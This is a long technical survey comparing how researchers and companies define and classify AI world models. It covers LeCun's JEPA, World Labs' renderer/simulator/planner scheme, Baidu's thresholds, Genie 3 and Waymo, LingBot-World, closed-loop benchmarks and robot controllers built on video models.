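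AMI Labs has not yet shown that it works there. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September Michael Rabbat, AMI Labs' vice-president for world models and a co-author of *V-JEPA 2*, described the company as in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products.

### Where LeCun and the April team part

LeCun and OpenWorldLib both reject Sora as a world model, but for different reasons. OpenWorldLib objects to a text-to-video generator's input. It says "the key lies not in the output format" and describes next-frame prediction as one format among several. LeCun objects to the pixel output, so he would still reject a generator that took input from a camera.

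They therefore judge other systems differently. An interactive generator such as Matrix-Game performs one of the April team's central tasks, but it is also a video generation system, and LeCun writes in his slides that a world model should not be one.

V-JEPA 2-AC is a clear example of what LeCun means by a world model. It also meets two of the April conditions, because it takes in camera images and predicts the results of actions. But its predictor was trained on four-second clips, which are too short to count as long-term memory. LeCun also considers persistent memory necessary for an intelligent system, but his diagrams show it as a separate module next to the world model, while the April team includes it in the definition.

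### Objections to the latent approach

LeCun's argument works best when the details a model can't predict are also unimportant, such as the movement of leaves. But whether a child standing at the kerb will step into the road is also hard to predict, and it matters more to the driver than anything else in view. A model trained to discard unpredictable details might discard this one too.

LeCun's answer is the latent variable $z$, which lets the model predict one future in which the child waits and another in which the child steps out. The planner can then prepare for the worse one. But V-JEPA 2-AC has no such variable and gives a single prediction for each action. *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey from August 2026, describes a JEPA that represents several possible futures, but its developers had studied it only in theory and in toy experiments.

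It is also hard to decide what is irrelevant before knowing the task. The code "fallen" is enough for someone who wants to know whether the pen is still standing, but useless for someone trying to catch it. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) therefore requires a good latent model to recover *all* the information about the state from its observations, so that the same model can serve different tasks. LeCun could reply that JEPA training already encourages the encoder to keep as much information as it can predict. A pen lying on the left will stay there, so recording the side helps with every later prediction. This makes the encoder less likely to lose that detail permanently, but it doesn't help at the moment the pen falls.

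Existing models also don't reliably ignore irrelevant details. DINO-WM predicts in a latent space without a pixel loss, but that was not enough to make it robust. Maes and colleagues found that changing only the background colour made it fail most of the time. Supporters can point out that DINO-WM uses an encoder trained separately on images, and *From Generation to Simulation* describes newer work that trains representations to stay the same when a scene's appearance changes.

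Planning also takes a lot of computation because, as *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) points out, the system searches through action sequences every time the robot moves. At 16 seconds per action, the 18 steps of V-JEPA 2-AC's pick-and-place task take almost five minutes of computing. That is much faster than the 72 minutes Cosmos needs, but too slow for catching a falling cup. LeWorldModel's faster planning partly addresses this problem.

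The distance to the goal can also mislead the planner. To reverse into a parking space, a driver usually has to pull forward past it first, which takes the car further from its final position. A planner that looks only one step ahead would reject that move. Longer plans or intermediate goals solve this, and LeCun has suggested training a separate, smaller representation in which distances are better suited to planning. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) called the results of earlier JEPA planners "promising yet still limited".

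A world model can predict abstract states and still learn from pixels. In the 2018 system, Ha and Schmidhuber trained V, the vision model, to rebuild frames, while M, the memory model, predicted only the compressed codes. Learning to rebuild frames prevents collapse, because the decoder can't reconstruct different frames if the encoder gives them all the same code. LeCun would object that V then has to use part of its code for details such as leaves. A designer might accept that drawback because people can inspect the rebuilt frames when the model makes a mistake.

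LeCun's broader claim that systems built on language models can't predict the consequences of their actions has become harder to defend since his April lecture. The GPT-6 Astra agent did well in Nvidia's simulated robot tests without a JEPA. LeCun could reply that this doesn't show the agent predicted anything. V-JEPA 2-AC worked with real objects, but only on a few simple tasks, and no test has yet compared it with the GPT-6 Astra agent on the same robot.

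## The case for sorting world models by function or level

LeCun and the April team each try to separate world models from everything else. World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's company, accepts a much wider range of systems as world models and sorts them by what they are for. On this view, a text-to-video generator is one kind of world model, good for some jobs and unsuitable for others. Other groups rank systems by ability, and some also set a minimum standard for calling a system a world model.

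### Renderers, simulators and planners

World Labs starts from the loop between agent and environment and sorts systems by which part of the loop they output:

- A renderer outputs observations, in the form of pixels for people to look at. Visual quality matters most. A generator that turns a prompt into a cinematic drone shot is a renderer, and so is Google's interactive Genie 3.
- A simulator outputs the state, including the shapes and positions of objects and how they react to forces. Architects can take measurements from it, and a robot controller can practise in it.
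- A planner outputs actions. It receives an observation and a goal and chooses what to do next. VLAs belong in this group.

In World Labs' example of a cup on a table, a renderer shows the cup from any angle, a simulator computes what happens when something pushes it, and a planner moves a hand to pick it up.

In reinforcement learning terms, a renderer corresponds to the observation model, $p(o_t | s_t)$, and a simulator corresponds to the state transition model, $p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)$. A planner supplies $\pi(a_t | o_t, g)$, the probability of choosing each action given an observation and a goal $g$. That formula describes the agent, such as a driver reversing into a parking space, rather than its environment.

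Calling a planner a world model is therefore a bigger departure from the older sense than calling Sora one. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a world model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action, from an agent, which selects the action. World Labs answers that rendering, simulating and planning all draw on the same knowledge of geometry and physics. That is plausible for a planner that predicts the effects of its movements, but a vision-language-action model (VLA) may have learned only which movement usually follows which image. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 points out that a robot that completes a grasp may be familiar only with one laboratory's objects, camera positions and movements.

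The renderer category has a different problem, because sorting by output groups Genie 3 with text-to-video generators. World Labs describes a renderer as the inverse of a planner because it takes in actions and produces observations. This is true of Genie 3, but a text-to-video generator takes in a prompt, so a user can't turn left halfway through and see what is there.

### Why World Labs puts simulators first

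Renderers are the most commercially mature of the three, but World Labs concludes that nobody can rely on one to design a building or train a robot. A renderer only has to produce a convincing view, so the buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless from above but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through the streets below. World Labs also acknowledges the limits of planners, whose demonstrations have almost all taken place in tightly controlled laboratories, with few objects and short tasks.

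The case for simulators is that a program with the full state can calculate both the view from any camera and the result of any push. The full state can't be calculated from a picture, because many states can produce the same picture.

This shows that an accurate state would be enough for rendering and planning, but not that a robot needs a model that outputs the state explicitly. World Labs itself mentions early work that uses a pretrained video renderer as the basis for predicting actions, and that approach has since advanced. 钛媒体's *世界模型变天了* (2026) describes GR00T 2, which Nvidia released in November. Nvidia started from its Cosmos video model and trained GR00T 2 to predict future images and robot actions together, without producing a 3D scene in between. On 50 tasks that the robot had never practised, it succeeded 40% of the time on average, and 95% after five demonstrations of each task.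 So at least one promising route from renderer to planner bypasses the simulator.

World Labs also lists serious obstacles to building simulators. Detailed 3D data is far scarcer than internet video. Generated geometry can look right even when surfaces pass through each other or objects have the wrong scale, and physics calculations based on it then give meaningless results. Simulating solids, liquids and cloth together takes far more computation than simulating one of them.

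The company's first product of this kind, Marble, turns text, images, video or a rough spatial sketch into a 3D environment. It outputs Gaussian splats, small coloured blobs that together look like a scene, and collision meshes, the surfaces a physics engine needs to detect collisions. Marble therefore supplies a starting state, and a separate engine has to calculate how it changes. Under the older definition, that calculation is the function of the world model.

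*This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5*, a robotics newsletter with its own list of five types, puts World Labs' work under static scenes. Its writer tried the software and described a "weightless world" in which the visitor floats through things. The newsletter counts non-interactive video as a world model but calls the status of hand-built simulators disputed, since nobody trained them to predict anything. So World Labs and the newsletter both sort world models into types, but they disagree about which systems count as world models.

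World Labs expects its three categories to merge eventually into one model that renders, simulates and plans. The April team wants a complete world model to do much the same things, but it calls only the complete system a world model, while World Labs also uses the name for the parts.

### Zhu Jun's five levels

Zhu Jun's team at Tsinghua University sorts world models by ability instead. According to 机器之心, its paper, *General World Models from First-Principles*, names three core abilities. Understanding turns observations into an estimate of the present state, imagination predicts the results of different choices, and action changes the world and produces new observations that correct the estimate. The team's levels describe how far a system has developed these abilities. The outlet illustrates the levels with a glass that someone has pushed to the edge of a table.

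| Level | What the system can do with the glass |
|---|---|
| 1. Generate a world | Show the glass slipping, hitting the floor and breaking |
| 2. Interact with a world | Continue the scene after a user changes the viewpoint or the direction of the push |
| 3. Act in the world | Judge whether the glass will fall and whether a hand can reach it in time, then produce the robot's grasp |
| 4. Autonomous world agent | Notice the danger without instructions, look for missing information and adjust after a failure |
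| 5. World organiser | Decide which of several agents catches the glass, clears the way or fetches tools, and reassign them when things change |

The team judges that existing systems have reached the first three levels. Levels 4 and 5 remain open, partly because these systems lack persistent memory and can't keep learning while in use.

Sorting world models by level has an advantage over using a single label because each level has its own criterion. Level 1 concerns whether the generated sequence is coherent, and level 2 concerns whether the world keeps responding. The scale can therefore include a text-to-video generator without crediting it with predicting the effects of actions.

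The order of the levels reflects the available data. Internet video is plentiful and shows how things usually move, but it rarely records the forces and intentions behind the movement. Robot recordings connect actions to results, but they are expensive and specific to one machine. The team therefore proposes learning broadly from video first, then adding smaller amounts of data with recorded actions. Motus2, a robot model from the company Shengshu, follows this plan. Its training used about 130,000 hours of first-person human video, but only a little over 100 hours of robot movements and matched human-robot data. The model generates several possible actions, predicts the result of each and picks the most promising, an ability that 机器之心 places between levels 3 and 4.

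Some systems don't reach the levels in order, although a scale of this kind implies that they do. V-JEPA 2-AC moved real cups with a robot arm, a level 3 task, but it can't generate video. A VLA might grasp the glass well without judging whether it is about to fall, which is only half of what level 3 describes. The top two levels measure initiative and teamwork, which belong to the agent more than to its model of the environment. The scale works better as a development plan for one family of systems than as a ranking of every system called a world model.

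### Levels for one step, many steps and revision

Chu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by treating a level as something a system does at a given moment. They survey more than 400 works and define three levels. A *predictor* predicts one step correctly. A *simulator* chains steps together to compare possible courses of action, and its results must obey the environment's rules. An *evolver* revises its own model when predictions keep failing. The same robot might use one-step prediction to steady its arm and a longer simulation to plan a route.

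In its simplest form, the chain multiplies the state transition formula by itself:

$$p(s_1, \dots, s_T | s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)$$

Long simulations deserve a separate level because errors accumulate over many steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 100 steps right only about 37% of the time.

The survey also sorts environments by the kind of rule that governs them: physical, digital, social or scientific. The digital category covers websites and computer programs, so the Code World Model fits there, although the April definition excludes it for having no physical world. But Chu and colleagues reserve "world model" for systems that can answer questions about what an intervention would change, and a generator that accepts no input after its prompt has trouble meeting that condition.

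### Baidu's two thresholds and three measures

On 3 November 2026, Baidu presented Apollo World, the model it uses to test its robotaxis, along with a standard for world models. Sia (2026), in *Baidu Unveils Apollo World*, lists the standard's two requirements and three measures of quality. 东方财富网's *百度首次披露Apollo World世界模型 提出“2+3”世界模型判定标尺* (2026) states explicitly that the requirements determine whether a system is a world model and the measures determine how good it is.

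The first requirement is causality. The model has to predict the next moment from the past and the present, without working backwards from a later picture. The second is interactivity, which means that an action from outside has to change what follows. Together they amount to

$$o_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot | o_1, \dots, o_t, a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

where nothing on the right comes from later than time $t$.

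A model can meet one of the two requirements without meeting the other. Suppose a generator receives the complete record of a test drive in advance, including the car's braking at second 10. The generator responds to the car's actions, but the braking can also influence earlier frames, so a pedestrian might hesitate at second 9 because the car is about to stop. A robotaxi tested against such pedestrians would seem safer than it is. Sora's first version, which generated all its frames together from a prompt, would fail both requirements.

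The three measures are physical accuracy (whether skills learned in the simulation still work in reality), persistence (whether objects and details drift during long runs), and real-time responsiveness (whether the model stays fast as the generated world becomes more complicated). Baidu thus treats consistency over time as a matter of degree, while the April definition requires long-term memory. Baidu also does not require perception, so a text adventure game could meet both of its thresholds.

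In Apollo World, other cars and pedestrians are AI agents that react when the robotaxi slows or changes lanes, instead of following a recorded script. Baidu says the system can simulate 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, about as much as a test car with a safety driver covers in three years. That figure doesn't measure how realistically the simulated pedestrians behave. 钛媒体 notes that Baidu is the only source of evidence that Apollo World meets the standard, and that the standard will matter only if other companies accept it.

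### Xing and colleagues' test of purpose

*Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) also sorts existing systems into families, but judges them all by one purpose, which is to let an agent simulate the actions open to it and choose among them. The model predicts the results of actions, as in the older sense, but starts from the agent's belief about the state, because the agent can't observe the state itself. In the paper's example, a person sees someone crying and imagines that offering help might leave the other person grateful or the helper tired. The paper's definition therefore covers social situations and thoughts as well as physical objects, and is much wider than the April team's on this point.

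Xing and colleagues exclude Sora and Veo from their definition because each produces a fixed sequence and gives an agent no way to compare alternatives. They count interactive game models such as Genie 2 as world models but criticise them for restrictive controls and for losing coherence after a minute or two. They describe the 3D scenes World Labs had shown by July 2025 as static and incomplete, and they doubt that V-JEPA 2 can handle complicated tasks like making breakfast. Their own design, PAN, keeps a training loss tied to actual observations, which LeCun's approach avoids.

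A revised version, *Critique of World Model*, has a milder abstract that presents the existing approaches as trade-offs. The stated purpose of a world model is unchanged.

### The same four systems under each scheme

The table applies the schemes to four types of system. An asterisk marks a verdict that follows from a scheme's wording but that its proposers did not state.

| Scheme | Text-to-video generator | Interactive video model | VLA | 3D scene generator |
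|---|---|---|---|---|
| April definition (Zeng and colleagues) | Outside the core tasks | Central task | Central task | Supporting task |
| World Labs | Renderer | Renderer | Planner | Simulator |
| Zhu Jun's team | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3, if it also predicts results* | Level 1 at most* |
| Baidu | No* | Yes* | No* | No* |
| Xing and colleagues | No | Yes, with limits | No* | Incomplete |
| Chu and colleagues | No* | Predictor or simulator* | No, it is an agent* | No* |

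The April row shows where the team places each task, but performing a task doesn't necessarily make a system a world model. The "no" verdicts for 3D scene generators apply to a system like Marble working alone. With a physics engine attached, it could respond to actions and would have a good case for being a world model under Baidu's standard.

Only the interactive video model clearly qualifies as a world model in every row. As expected, World Labs and Zhu Jun's team include the text-to-video generator and the others exclude it. The schemes differ just as sharply on the VLA, although it has attracted much less argument. The April team and World Labs both include it, while every scheme that requires a predicted next state excludes a VLA that only chooses actions. The April definition is therefore stricter about video than the older sense of the term, but looser about robots.

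### Commercial interests

Most of these proposals suit the companies and research groups that made them. World Labs, which sells Marble, ranks simulators as the most consequential category. Shengshu hosts the paper on the five levels, and the company's Vidu video generator, interactive Vidu S1 and Motus robot models fit the first three levels neatly. Baidu's standard describes what a robotaxi company needs from a simulator. Xing's group has built PAN, and *PAN* (2025) reports tests of it on a benchmark that rewards simulating actions and planning with the results. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), which introduces that benchmark, defines a world model much as Xing and colleagues do.

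The April definition is a partial exception. Twelve of its contributors list Kuaishou's Kling team as an affiliation, and Kling leads the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's November leaderboard of world models. Yet the definition excludes the text-to-video generation that Kling is known for.

Some of the arguments hold up regardless of who makes them. Baidu's two thresholds describe what Schmidhuber's model network did in 1990, decades before robotaxis. Baidu's speed measure depends more on the business, because a slow model could still be excellent for planning where to put machines in a new factory. World Labs is right that a picture doesn't determine a state, and it applies this point to its own renderer, RTFM. Its claim that simulators are the key to everything else is harder to defend after GR00T 2.

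### What a definition and a taxonomy can each do

A yes-or-no definition with clear conditions can settle whether a company is using the term fairly. However, it also groups very different systems together. The April definition excludes both a web search and a model that correctly predicts how a program will run, so a researcher learns almost nothing about either from that classification.

A taxonomy gives more useful answers than a yes-or-no definition. A robotics company that needs a training environment learns more from the label "renderer" than from "not a world model", because the objects a renderer produces may have no reliable shape behind their appearance. But sorting by output excludes very little. A thermostat receives a temperature reading and a target and outputs an action, so by output alone it is a planner. World Labs could exclude it using its general description of world models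 as systems that learn the structure of space and time. It would then be using that description as a definition, which would also exclude a physics engine written by hand.

The two approaches can work together, and some researchers have used both. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (Yue et al., 2025) treats a video generator as a hidden world model joined to a renderer and sorts such systems into generations, beginning with those that produce short, realistic clips. Two of the Kling researchers who worked on it, Xintao Wang and Pengfei Wan, contributed to the April definition five months later.

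Baidu's proposal is the most practical because it sets a threshold for what counts as a world model and measures quality separately. People can agree that a system is a world model and still call it a bad one. Its weakness is that the three quality measures have no pass marks. Persistence could mean ten seconds without drift or ten hours, and a company could choose whichever its own model achieves.

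## Does a world model have to respond to actions?

Xing and colleagues reject Sora as a world model because an agent can't use it to compare possible actions, while World Labs counts such generators as world models and classes them as renderers. The disagreement is about the difference between passive prediction, which covers what usually happens next, and action-conditioned prediction, which covers what happens if the agent takes a particular action. The two predictions can differ widely for the same scene.

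### The driver at the yellow light

Suppose a company films drivers as they approach a yellow light. Of these drivers, 95% brake and 5% accelerate. Braking is safe 99% of the time, but accelerating is safe only 60% of the time. A video model learns to continue the clips without any record of what the drivers did. If it learns perfectly, the share of its own clips that end safely will be

$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.9705$$

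or about 97%. As a forecast of ordinary traffic, this is right. But a planner in a self-driving car that is considering acceleration needs the 60%, and it would take a terrible risk if it relied on the 97%.

Training on such clips also does little to correct a model that gets the 60% wrong. If the model estimates a 90% chance that accelerating is safe, its overall forecast rises only from 97.05% to 98.55%. The estimate the planner uses is then off by 30 percentage points, while the passive forecast is off by only 1.5.

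Recording each driver's action helps, but it may not be enough, because drivers choose their actions for reasons the camera can miss. Suppose the camera shows only the road ahead, while the driver can also see the side street. Accelerating is safe 70% of the time when the side street is clear and 20% when it isn't. If 80% of the drivers who accelerated had a clear side street, their clips give the familiar figure:

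$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.60$$

If a planner can't see the side street, the street might be clear only half the times the planner accelerates. Its chance of a safe crossing is then $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.45$. The 60% was true of people who had a good reason to accelerate, which the planner lacks. One remedy is to collect data from agents that act at random, as Ha and Schmidhuber did in 2018, so that the actions don't depend on anything hidden.

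### A text prompt as a coarse action

Supporters of video generators have a good reply to the yellow-light example. A user who wants to know about acceleration can type "the driver accelerates through the yellow light", and the generator should then show the result. The definition of a world model in Nvidia's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, an article on robot controllers, requires the prediction to depend on "some action abstraction such as language, robot actions, or latent actions". Under that definition, a generator that takes an image and a prompt already responds to actions.

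The article includes a small test with Google's Veo 3.1, which had no extra training on robots. Veo was given one picture of a robot arm near a toaster and a prompt for the arm to push down the lever and then pick up an orange. It produced smooth motion towards both objects in the right order, but the lever didn't go all the way down, and at times the arm seemed to pull it up. The robot's two-fingered gripper turned into a four-fingered hand, and the arm became a different one with fewer joints. This single attempt gives no error rate, but it shows that a generator can follow the meaning of an instruction without keeping the robot the same.

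The user fixes a text prompt before the prediction starts. This matters less for planning than when an agent has to react *during* the prediction, as a driver does when practising in a simulator. V-JEPA 2's planner also fixes its actions before each prediction, and a planner could do the same with ten prompts and compare the ten clips.

More seriously, a caption selects for the kind of clip that people film and share. Suppose 1,000 drivers accelerate at yellow lights, and 600 cross safely while 400 do not. People upload all 400 dangerous crossings but only one in ten of the safe ones, because few people want to watch an uneventful drive. The generator then learns from 60 safe clips and 400 dangerous ones, so its clips for this prompt end safely only 13% of the time. The actual rate is 60%, so the generator gets the outcome wrong even though the prompt specifies the action correctly.

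Words are also imprecise. "Turn left" could mean a turn of 20 degrees or 90, and a robot's motors need an exact number.

### How developers make a video generator interactive

Developers now routinely convert video generators into models that respond to commands. They add an input for actions, train on some video with recorded actions, and change the network so that it generates video a little at a time. *Advancing Open-source World Models* (Robbyant Team, 2026) describes each step for LingBot-World, an open model from Robbyant, part of China's Ant Group.

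The team started with Wan2.2, a generator that animates a still image and has no input for actions. The converted model has two networks with about 14 billion parameters each. One handles the early, noisy stages of generation, which settle the layout of the scene, and the other adds the fine detail. Before adding the controls, the team trained the model on progressively longer videos, from 5 seconds up to 60.

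The data came from ordinary footage, recorded games and scenes rendered in Unreal Engine. In the games, software recorded each key press alongside the frame on the screen. Ordinary footage has no such record, so the team used other software to estimate how the camera had moved. This works because a camera's movement is visible in the picture. A film of a walk down a corridor shows most of what the command "forward" specifies, but a film of a hand holding a cup doesn't show how hard the fingers press.

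Like the yellow-light clips, real footage has a gap, since most of it shows the camera moving forward. The team used Unreal Engine to add movements that people seldom film, such as randomised paths, full turns on the spot, and routes that return to an earlier place. It also wrote captions that describe the scenery but no movement, so the text determines what is in the scene and the commands determine where the camera goes.

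The commands enter the network as numbers. For the keys W, A, S and D, the model receives a 1 for each key the user holds and a 0 for the others, so W and D together give (1, 0, 0, 1). Camera rotation enters as a geometric description of the lines of sight. New layers turn this action signal $a$ into a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$, which adjust the network's internal values:

$$h' = \gamma(a)\,\hat{h} + \beta(a)$$

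Here $\hat{h}$ denotes the normalised values in one layer, and $h'$ the values the network uses from there on. Pressing a different key changes the scale and shift, which pushes the generated frames towards a different movement.

At this stage the team froze the main network and trained only the new layers, because high-quality video with recorded actions is rare or synthetic, and retraining the whole model on it could have made its pictures less realistic. The method's success is good evidence that the frozen network could already show a room from a position further forward, since the new layers only select among the changes it can produce. This network differed from the original generator, though, because it had already trained on the longer videos, including some from games.

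The model now took actions as input, but it still generated all the frames together and so needed every command in advance. To make it interactive, the team divided the video into chunks and blocked each chunk from drawing on later ones. They then trained a faster version that needs only a few steps to remove the noise. During this training the model continued its own earlier output instead of real video, so it learned to recover from its mistakes. The final model generates 16 frames per second with a delay of less than a second.

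The Robbyant Team compared LingBot-World with two rivals on 100 generated videos. LingBot-World scored 0.89 for the amount of movement, against 0.76 and 0.72 for the rivals. But none of the six measures in the comparison tests whether the video followed the user's commands. *WorldRoamBench* (2026), an outside test, measures this and ranks LingBot-World third for following actions from a first-person view, but only tenth for memory. The available actions are mostly movements through a scene. The team acknowledges that picking up a particular cup from a cluttered table remains difficult.

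Matrix-Game 2.0, the Skywork model that OpenWorldLib also runs, shows how little labelled video a small model can need. In *Matrix-game 2.0*, He, Peng and colleagues (2025) started with a generator of 1.3 billion parameters and removed its text input, arguing that captions bias a model towards the logic of language and away from physical laws. Adding action layers brought the total to 1.8 billion parameters. The main training set had about 800 hours of video with recorded actions, most from Unreal Engine and the rest from Minecraft, plus 85 hours of real scenes.

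In one experiment, He and colleagues kept the action layers in only half of the network's blocks. The score for following keyboard input went from 0.91 to 0.92 and the score for mouse input stayed at 0.95, so steering takes up only a modest part of the network. The model does worse in scenes unlike its training data, where the picture can become oversaturated or lose coherence if the user looks up or walks forward for a long time.

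More labelled data would help, but *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026) notes that it is hard to find one source with accurate actions, accurate camera positions and widely varied scenes. In *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead changed the order of training for LingBot-World 2.0. They trained it to generate from past frames and commands before they made the fast version, and they report that a session can now continue without a fixed limit.

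### Genie 3 and the Waymo World Model

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is the best-known interactive video model. The original Genie, from 2024, showed that a model can learn to respond to actions without training on recorded actions. From unlabelled internet video, it learned a set of codes, called latent actions, for the changes between frames. A user can choose among these codes to control what happens next.

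Latent actions weaken the claim that passive video can't teach a model about actions. However, a model's learned code for "the view shifts left" isn't a command that a real machine can follow. As Nvidia points out, Genie doesn't convert its codes into motor commands, so a robot would need some labelled data to connect the two.

In February 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced a simulator built on Genie 3. Waymo (2026) explains that most driving simulators learn only from their own company's recordings, so they have few examples of rare events. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further for driving, including to produce lidar data, the distances its cars measure with lasers.

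Engineers can control Waymo's simulator in three ways. A text prompt changes the weather or creates an entire scene, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. A scene layout sets the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. Exact driving inputs determine what the robotaxi does. LingBot-World similarly separates scenery from movement.

The driving inputs let engineers study cases like the yellow light. In one of Waymo's examples, the car yielded in a recorded drive, and engineers want to know whether it could have kept going safely. The recording shows only what happened after it yielded. An older method reconstructs the recorded street in 3D, but its images degrade when the new route passes places the cameras never saw. The generative model fills in those places.

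A simulated street can look convincing even if the simulator is wrong about what the other drivers would have done. Waymo shows examples but gives no accuracy figures, and nobody can check the alternative for a single drive, because the car can't both yield and drive on. But with nearly 200 million autonomous miles, Waymo could check the averages by comparing simulated and real outcomes across thousands of similar junctions where its cars sometimes yielded and sometimes did not. It can't do this for the tornado. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo expects the simulator to help it expand to more markets, so the accuracy of these predictions matters in practice.

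### Whether the predictions help an agent

The best way to find out whether a model's predictions are useful is to let an agent act on them. The 2026 survey *World Model for Robot Learning* describes these closed-loop tests as stricter than judging finished videos, because accumulated errors can make the agent lose control.

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a closed-loop test that accepts many kinds of video model. At each step, a program proposes several plans, the video model predicts what the agent would see under each, another program scores the predictions, and the agent carries out the best plan. A shared interface translates the plans into the input each video model accepts. For a text-to-video model, it turns each movement into a phrase and joins the phrases into a prompt. The test therefore compares prompts directly with proper action inputs.

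In the recognition task, an agent moves around a building to identify an object that is partly hidden or visible only from an awkward angle. In the navigation task, it must find the place where someone took a given photograph. Without a video model, a vision-language model succeeded in 50.3% of the recognition trials and 35.4% of the navigation trials. The table shows the success rates after Zhang and colleagues added a video model, first with text prompts and then with action inputs and further training on recorded actions.

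| Video model | Recognition, text prompts | Recognition, action inputs | Navigation, text prompts | Navigation, action inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 55.4% | 60.3% | 36.8% | 41.7% |
| Wan2.1 | 58.3% | 62.6% | 38.2% | 45.1% |
| Wan2.2, 14B version | 59.5% | 62.4% | 43.1% | 46.5% |

Text prompts have some value as actions, since every model in the table helped the agent even before the model was trained on actions. Runway's Gen4, a commercial generator that took only text prompts, had the highest recognition score, at 64.8%. But within each row, action inputs and the extra training improved the result further, except for a smaller version of Wan2.2, which hardly improved.

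These differences are not very precise. The navigation task has 144 trials, so Wan2.1's improvement from 38.2% to 45.1% amounts to ten more successes. The extra training also used images from the same simulator as the tests, though from different buildings, so some of the gain may come from learning what the simulator looks like.

With only 400 labelled examples, Wan2.1's recognition score rose by about 2 points, and with 80,000 it rose by about 5. Zhang and colleagues also found that success depended more on how faithfully a model followed commands than on how good its videos looked. They warn that in unfamiliar surroundings, video models "may revert to training priors or ignore action controls". In the yellow-light example, the planner would enter "accelerate" and get a video of a car braking, because cars in the training videos usually brake at yellow lights.

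The results were weaker when a robot arm had to handle objects. The agent succeeded in 44.5% of trials without a video model, and no generator improved on this before the extra training. After the training, the best generator raised the success rate to 46.5%. A different controller improved from 24% to 44.7% with a video model. A video model can therefore make a poor controller much better, but it added little to a stronger one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the difficulty of predicting contact, friction and the robot's own movements.

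*From Generation to Simulation* describes RoboWM-Bench, a test that extracts a robot's actions from a generated video and carries them out. This exposes movements that look right but don't work.

### Testing robots inside Veo

A model can also help compare controllers before anyone tries them on a real robot. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted Veo 2, a text-to-video generator, for this purpose by training it further on a large collection of robot recordings. The new version takes a picture of the scene and a series of robot positions, and predicts what four cameras around the robot will record.

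As in the 2018 Doom experiment, the controller acts on predictions instead of real observations. People watched each 8-second episode and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The team compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The comparison covered eight versions of a controller and five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag.

Veo ranked the versions accurately, although its predicted success rates were too low. An accurate ranking is often enough for choosing between options. If a simulator predicts that braking is safe 90% of the time and accelerating 50%, when the true figures are 99% and 60%, a planner will still brake. But an engineer who has to prove that a robot succeeds 99% of the time would need the actual rates.

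The team also changed the scenes by adding stuffed toys, a coloured cloth or an unfamiliar object to pick up. For the best controller, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. Veo correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce success the most and stuffed toys the least. The correlation is based on only a few kinds of change, so a single different result could shift it a lot.

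The safety tests show more clearly why action-conditioned prediction is useful. In one simulated scene, a person's hand was close to a red block, and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The controller moved the gripper to the block and touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. When the team repeated both scenes with real props, the controller made the same mistakes. A passive model of how robots usually behave would have been little help, because the danger came from this controller's actions.

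Veo still made errors with small objects and contact, and in one clip a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. But Veo began as an ordinary text-to-video generator, the type that the April definition excludes, and it became a world model in the older sense when given an action input and enough robot data.

### Robot controllers built on video models

In 2026, several groups went further and turned video models into robot controllers. These world-action models start from a video generator and learn to produce robot movements as well as pictures. Vision-language-action models usually start from a model that learned to describe images in words. The argument for starting from video is that a generator has already learned to connect an instruction such as "open the drawer" with a change in the scene.

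DreamZero, which Nvidia built on a 14-billion-parameter Wan model, is the main early success. In April 2026 it scored 1,750 on RoboArena, a test of open-ended tasks on real robots, compared with 1,622 for Pi-0.5, a leading vision-language-action model. Nvidia describes these as Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a 128-point lead means winning about 68% of direct comparisons. The systems also differ in size and training data, so the lead can't be attributed to video alone.

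Nvidia previewed a successor based on DreamZero in March. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), the company's own account of its November announcements, presents the finished model as GR00T 2. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports that its training data included about 403,000 hours of first-person video of people, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with a handheld gripper, and 23,500 hours of people operating robots by remote control. Only about 5% of these hours came from robots.

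As Nvidia increased the amount of human video, the model's average progress on 72 real robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%. In another experiment, a robot placed and wetted filter paper in a laboratory funnel with 65% success after seeing only people do the task. The robot still needed general data about its own movements, but these results count against the view that recorded actions are the only data from which a system can learn to act.

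GR00T 2's joint prediction of pictures and actions also complicates the question of what responding to actions means. The formula on the left describes it, with $\ell$ for the instruction, and the one on the right gives the prediction a planner needs for an action it supplies:

$$p(o_{t+1}, a_t | o_t, \ell) \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad p(o_{t+1} | o_t, a_t)$$

In the formula on the left, the action is an output. In principle, dividing the joint prediction by the probability of a chosen action gives the prediction for that action. But the result is reliable only for actions the model has seen often enough. A model trained on drivers who nearly always brake would again have few examples of acceleration to learn from.

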